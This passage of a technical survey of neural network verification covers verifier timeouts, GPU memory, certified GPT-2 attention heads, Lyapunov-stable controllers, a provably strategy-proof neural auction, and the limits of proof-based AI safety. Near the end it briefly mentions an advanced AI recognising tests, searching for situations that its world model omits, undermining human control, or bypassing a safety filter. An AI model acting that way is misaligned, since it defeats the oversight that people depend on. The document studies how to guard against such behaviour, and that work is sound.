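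Even such training leaves many queries undecided, as Kaulen's six image classifiers from an earlier section show. The true robust accuracy of each network lies between the share of images that α,β-CROWN proved robust and that share plus the timeouts:

| Dataset and radius | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.0–72.6% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.5–36.8% | 34.6–35.9% |
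| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.8–30.2% | 28.4–32.4% |

The ranges overlap in every row, so these results cannot show which network in each pair is more robust. At radius 2/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network's verified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wider network's, but the wider network had more than twice as many timeouts, which could account for the whole difference.

Verification of the six networks timed out 2,994 times at 1,000 seconds each, or about 35 days of computing without a verdict. Kaulen argues that better training methods have limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees with a reasonable amount of computation. For the competition, he chose 60 queries of varied difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 within six minutes each, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples,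 as many as the winner, but did not prove any properties.

### Memory, and the step to language models

A network can also be too large for the verifier's GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that standard bound-propagation programs keep all weights and all relaxation coefficients on one GPU. The coefficients can take up far more memory than the weights. VGG-16's weights take up about half a gigabyte, but a full table with one coefficient for each pair of an input value and a second-layer ReLU would take up about 1.9 terabytes. If only one pixel can change, the table needs less than 40 megabytes.

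Verifiers avoid building such matrices in full, for example by computing bounds for only some neurons at a time, but this takes longer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin instead split the matrices across several GPUs, using two techniques developed for training large models, and apply this to the library behind α,β-CROWN. The extra memory allows the verifier to compute bounds for a larger network, but it does not tighten those bounds or reduce the number of cases.

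Language models combine several of these difficulties. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. But it is a transformer, and a change to its input affects hundreds of numbers for each word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether findings about GPT-2's attention heads, the parts that determine which earlier words the model draws on, still hold when the input changes slightly. For one of the paper's questions, its zonotope-based method certified 47.9% of 480 cases in the second layer at a radius of 0.001, while CROWN certified 0.2%. These certificates cover only the model's first two layers, not the text it produces.

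*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies CORA to language models, notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle large networks. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, who also work on NeuralSAT, are developing ZonoGPT, which they present as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. A verifier uses an abstract domain, a family of sets such as zonotopes, to enclose a network's possible values, but such enclosures alone do not make the verifier complete.

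## What exact verification offers for the safety of advanced AI

A robustness proof covers a small region around one input. But for some small networks, complete verifiers can prove that the network does its whole job correctly in every situation within a stated range. The clearest examples are controllers for machines and, since October 2026, an auction.

### A controller that works from every starting state

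A controller reads the state of a machine, such as a drone's position, tilt and speed, and returns a command. Engineers want to know that the machine will settle at a target state. They can prove this with a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the proof as a query over a box B of states. Let x be the current state and x′ the state one step later. For every x in B, at least one of these must hold:

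- V(x) ≥ ρ, which means that x lies outside the region to be certified
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is still in B.

The constant ρ sets the size of the certified region, and κ sets how fast V must fall. Each state in the region leads to another in the region with a lower V, so the same condition applies again at the next step. Checking one step therefore covers flights of any length. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about 0.5% of its starting value after 50 steps.

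*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes such a query for a drone that moves in a vertical plane. The controller is a shallow ReLU network, V is a quadratic function, and nonlinear formulas describe how the drone moves. The verifier treats all of this as one function of the drone's state, which is six numbers. α,β-CROWN checks the condition by splitting the box of states. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) also uses bisection to search for the largest ρ the verifier can prove.

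The proof assumes that these formulas describe the real drone. Some researchers have instead used approximations, such as the second neural network that models the machine in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021). *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) avoids this approximation with sound and complete tests for the exact smooth equations. It also proves that checking a piecewise-linear Lyapunov function is coNP-complete, as is proving an ordinary query unsat.

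### An auction in which lying does not pay

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, used a network to decide who wins a single item. They wanted the auction to be strategy-proof, meaning that no bidder can gain by misstating what the item is worth to them.

A theorem by the economist Roger Myerson expresses this aim as a formula. The rule for choosing the winner must be monotone, meaning that a winner who raises their bid while the others keep theirs still wins. Otherwise, a bidder might win with a bid of 0.6 but lose with 0.7, and if the item is worth 0.7 to them, they would gain by bidding 0.6. In a monotone auction, charging the winner the lowest bid that would still have won removes every incentive to bid something other than what the item is worth to them.

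The network has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Its inputs are n bids between 0 and 1, and its n + 1 outputs are scores for each bidder and for leaving the item unsold. For each bidder i and each other outcome j, a MILP solver looks for the largest violation:

maximise b′ᵢ − bᵢ, where i wins with bᵢ, j wins with b′ᵢ, and the other bids stay the same.

Each program contains two copies of the network, with 80 ReLUs in total. Five bidders require 25 programs. If every program either has a maximum of zero or has no solution, the rule is monotone for all possible bids.

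If the check fails, the counterexamples go back into training. As a last resort, a second set of programs runs after the bids arrive to find the highest bid at which the apparent winner would still lose. The auction then sells to that bidder only above this price. Guo and colleagues needed these steps for only two of their 65 bid distributions. For the others, at most ten training runs produced a monotone network.

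The proof did not cost much revenue. This table shows how far average revenue fell below an upper limit that no strategy-proof auction can exceed:

| Bidders | Verified network | Second-price auction with the best minimum price | RegretNet, made strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) explains that the training of RegretNet, an earlier neural auction, only penalises the measured gain from lying. Guo and colleagues argue that the remaining violations inflate its revenue. With five bidders, the strategy-proof version earned less than the much simpler second-price auction.

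Verifying the auction requires fewer assumptions about the world than verifying the drone, because the network itself defines the auction's rules. The distribution of bids affects only revenue, not strategy-proofness. The proof does assume that bidders act alone, so it does not rule out collusion.

### The proposal to extend this to advanced AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only reliable way to control artificial general intelligence. They want developers to run only systems that provably never lie, escape or invent biological weapons. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues say such a guarantee needs three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model.

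The drone proof has all three parts: the equations of motion, the Lyapunov condition and the verifier, α,β-CROWN. For advanced AI, each part faces different obstacles, and a faster solver would improve only the verifier.

### What faster solvers could change

Frontier language models are far too large for today's complete verifiers, and even for controllers *Closing the Loop* calls scalability "the central obstacle".

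Branch-and-bound can also become intractable as the number of state variables grows, according to *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026). *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) gives a similar reason for using bound propagation instead of exact methods.

One response is to train networks that are easier to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The method splits regions where the bounds are too loose during training, and the final verification starts from those smaller regions. For the drone, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region became 16 times as large. In a harder version, where the controller must estimate the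 state from sensor readings, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours. Li and colleagues report a smaller, fivefold speedup for a drone.

These results show that how hard a network is to verify depends partly on choices its developers make. But the networks are tiny, and training for verifiability can make a network less capable, as it did for the image classifiers in earlier sections. A developer would have to accept a less capable network, perhaps while competitors did not.

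AI systems could also help search for proofs, which a small checker could then confirm. This would make it easier to prove a given property, but someone would still have to specify the right property.

### Harm has no agreed formula

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a language model never helps anyone build a weapon. The inputs are easy to define as all sequences of tokens (the word fragments that the model reads) up to some length. The unsafe outputs are much harder to define, because there is no agreed formula for whether a text helps. That depends on its meaning, what the reader already knows and what the reader does next.

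The developer could use a second network, trained to recognise harmful text, and try to prove that the score it gives the model's output always stays below a threshold. This query is well defined, but the classifier can make mistakes. If it misses harmful instructions written in code, the model can satisfy the property and still give those instructions.

Even experts working on small systems can get a specification wrong. One ACAS Xu property was too strict, and the researchers later accepted the behaviour it prohibited. Shi and colleagues point out that a Lyapunov condition can be too weak, since training can satisfy it by making V large everywhere, which leaves a correct proof that covers almost no states. They add a training term to keep the certified region large.

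Biology is even harder to model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals that depend on such models would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not think this can replace work on AI safety.

Ordinary code can enforce some simple limits without any analysis of the network. For example, it can block payments if an AI agent tries to spend more than $1,000 without approval. Network verification is most useful when the property is precise but depends on a complicated computation, as it does for the drone and the auction.

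### Small regions and unusual situations

A proof of local robustness avoids the specification problem, but it doesn't show whether the network's answer is right or how the network behaves outside the region it covers. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a radius of 0.1 covers at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images, or about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸. Proofs for thousands of test images would still leave almost every possible image uncovered.

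Language adds another difficulty. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a verifier can prove that a property still holds when these numbers change by up to some radius. But if the radius is smaller than the distance to any other token, the original prompt is the only real prompt the proof covers. Covering many prompts means covering many combinations of tokens, and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

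Local proofs are still valuable against small changes, such as noise in a camera image. They are much less relevant to the concern that an advanced system might behave well in familiar situations and badly in unusual ones. The drone proof covers unusual states too, but only because six numbers describe each state in the model.

### When the model of the world is wrong

Take a machine whose state x is a single number between −1 and 1. Without a controller, x grows by 20% at each step. The model of the machine is x′ = 1.2x + u, and the controller returns

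u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = −x.

The next state is then 0.2x, so V = |x| falls by 80% per step. This proof is correct for a motor that delivers the full commanded force. If the real motor delivers only a tenth of that force, the next state is 1.1x and the machine moves away from the target.

A better query can include this uncertainty. If the motor delivers between 50% and 100% of the commanded force, the next state lies between 0.2x and 0.7x, so V still falls by at least 30%. Li and colleagues give a general condition for disturbances such as wind. If the disturbances add at most v to V at each step, and v ≤ κρ, then V stays at or below (1 − κ)ρ + v ≤ ρ. But someone still has to measure the real system to establish the limit v.

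The same issue arises in the field's benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues describe a drone benchmark in which a ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. A proof about this network also holds for the original equations only if the query allows for the approximation error. Sasaki and colleagues describe an aircraft benchmark that assumes the intruder keeps to a fixed horizontal course and a pilot who receives "clear of conflict" chooses among three vertical accelerations. The proof does not cover a pilot who does something else.

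A proof can still be useful when its model of the world is imperfect. Engineers build safe bridges with imperfect models by measuring the likely errors and adding a margin. This approach is less reassuring when an advanced AI might search for situations the model leaves out. In a small example of such a search, Jia and Rinard looked for inputs where rounding errors change a verified classifier's answer.

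A proof also applies to one set of weights. Someone who uses a model over the internet cannot check that the provider is running those weights.

### Verified parts around a large model

A developer can leave a large model unverified and prove properties of a smaller component that limits what the model can do. Control theory offers a precise way to do this for physical systems, using a barrier function h that is zero or positive exactly in the safe states. Li and colleagues show how to prove that, in every safe state, at least one allowed command keeps h from falling faster than a permitted rate. That rate shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe region, so the system can avoid leaving it.

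A filter can then let the large model's command through if it meets this condition, and otherwise replace it with one that does. For example, the large model might choose a drone's destination while the filter prevents collisions. The guarantee holds only if the sensors are accurate, the model of the drone is good, and the large model cannot bypass the filter.

A text filter has no comparable barrier function. A robustness proof for a harmful-text classifier would show that small changes to the input cannot change its classification, but that classification could still be wrong. Splitting a large network into verified parts, as CoVeNN does, saves memory but doesn't provide the missing specification.

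### Exact answers as a test for cheaper methods

Complete verifiers can also help researchers develop methods for networks that are too large to verify. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to check an attack. Researchers could test other methods the same way on small networks, where a verifier can establish whether a rare failure exists.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is looking for methods of this kind, which need less computation. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) describe the long-term goal as finding out whether a highly intelligent system would undermine human control in unusual situations. They doubt that testing is enough, because the system may recognise a test. They therefore want methods that estimate a network's behaviour from its weights.

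ARC's contest starts with a much simpler task, estimating the average output of a random ReLU network over random inputs. The networks have eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each, or 2,048 ReLUs in total. This is close to the size of the CORA competition networks, so complete verifiers can settle some questions about small input regions. But the contest's goal is to estimate an average over all inputs, and a good estimate of an average can still miss a very rare failure.

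Hilton and colleagues report that their methods beat sampling on wide networks but fail as the number of layers grows. Exact answers could reveal similar failures in methods meant to detect rare behaviour, but only on small networks, and a method that passes there might still fail on a frontier model.
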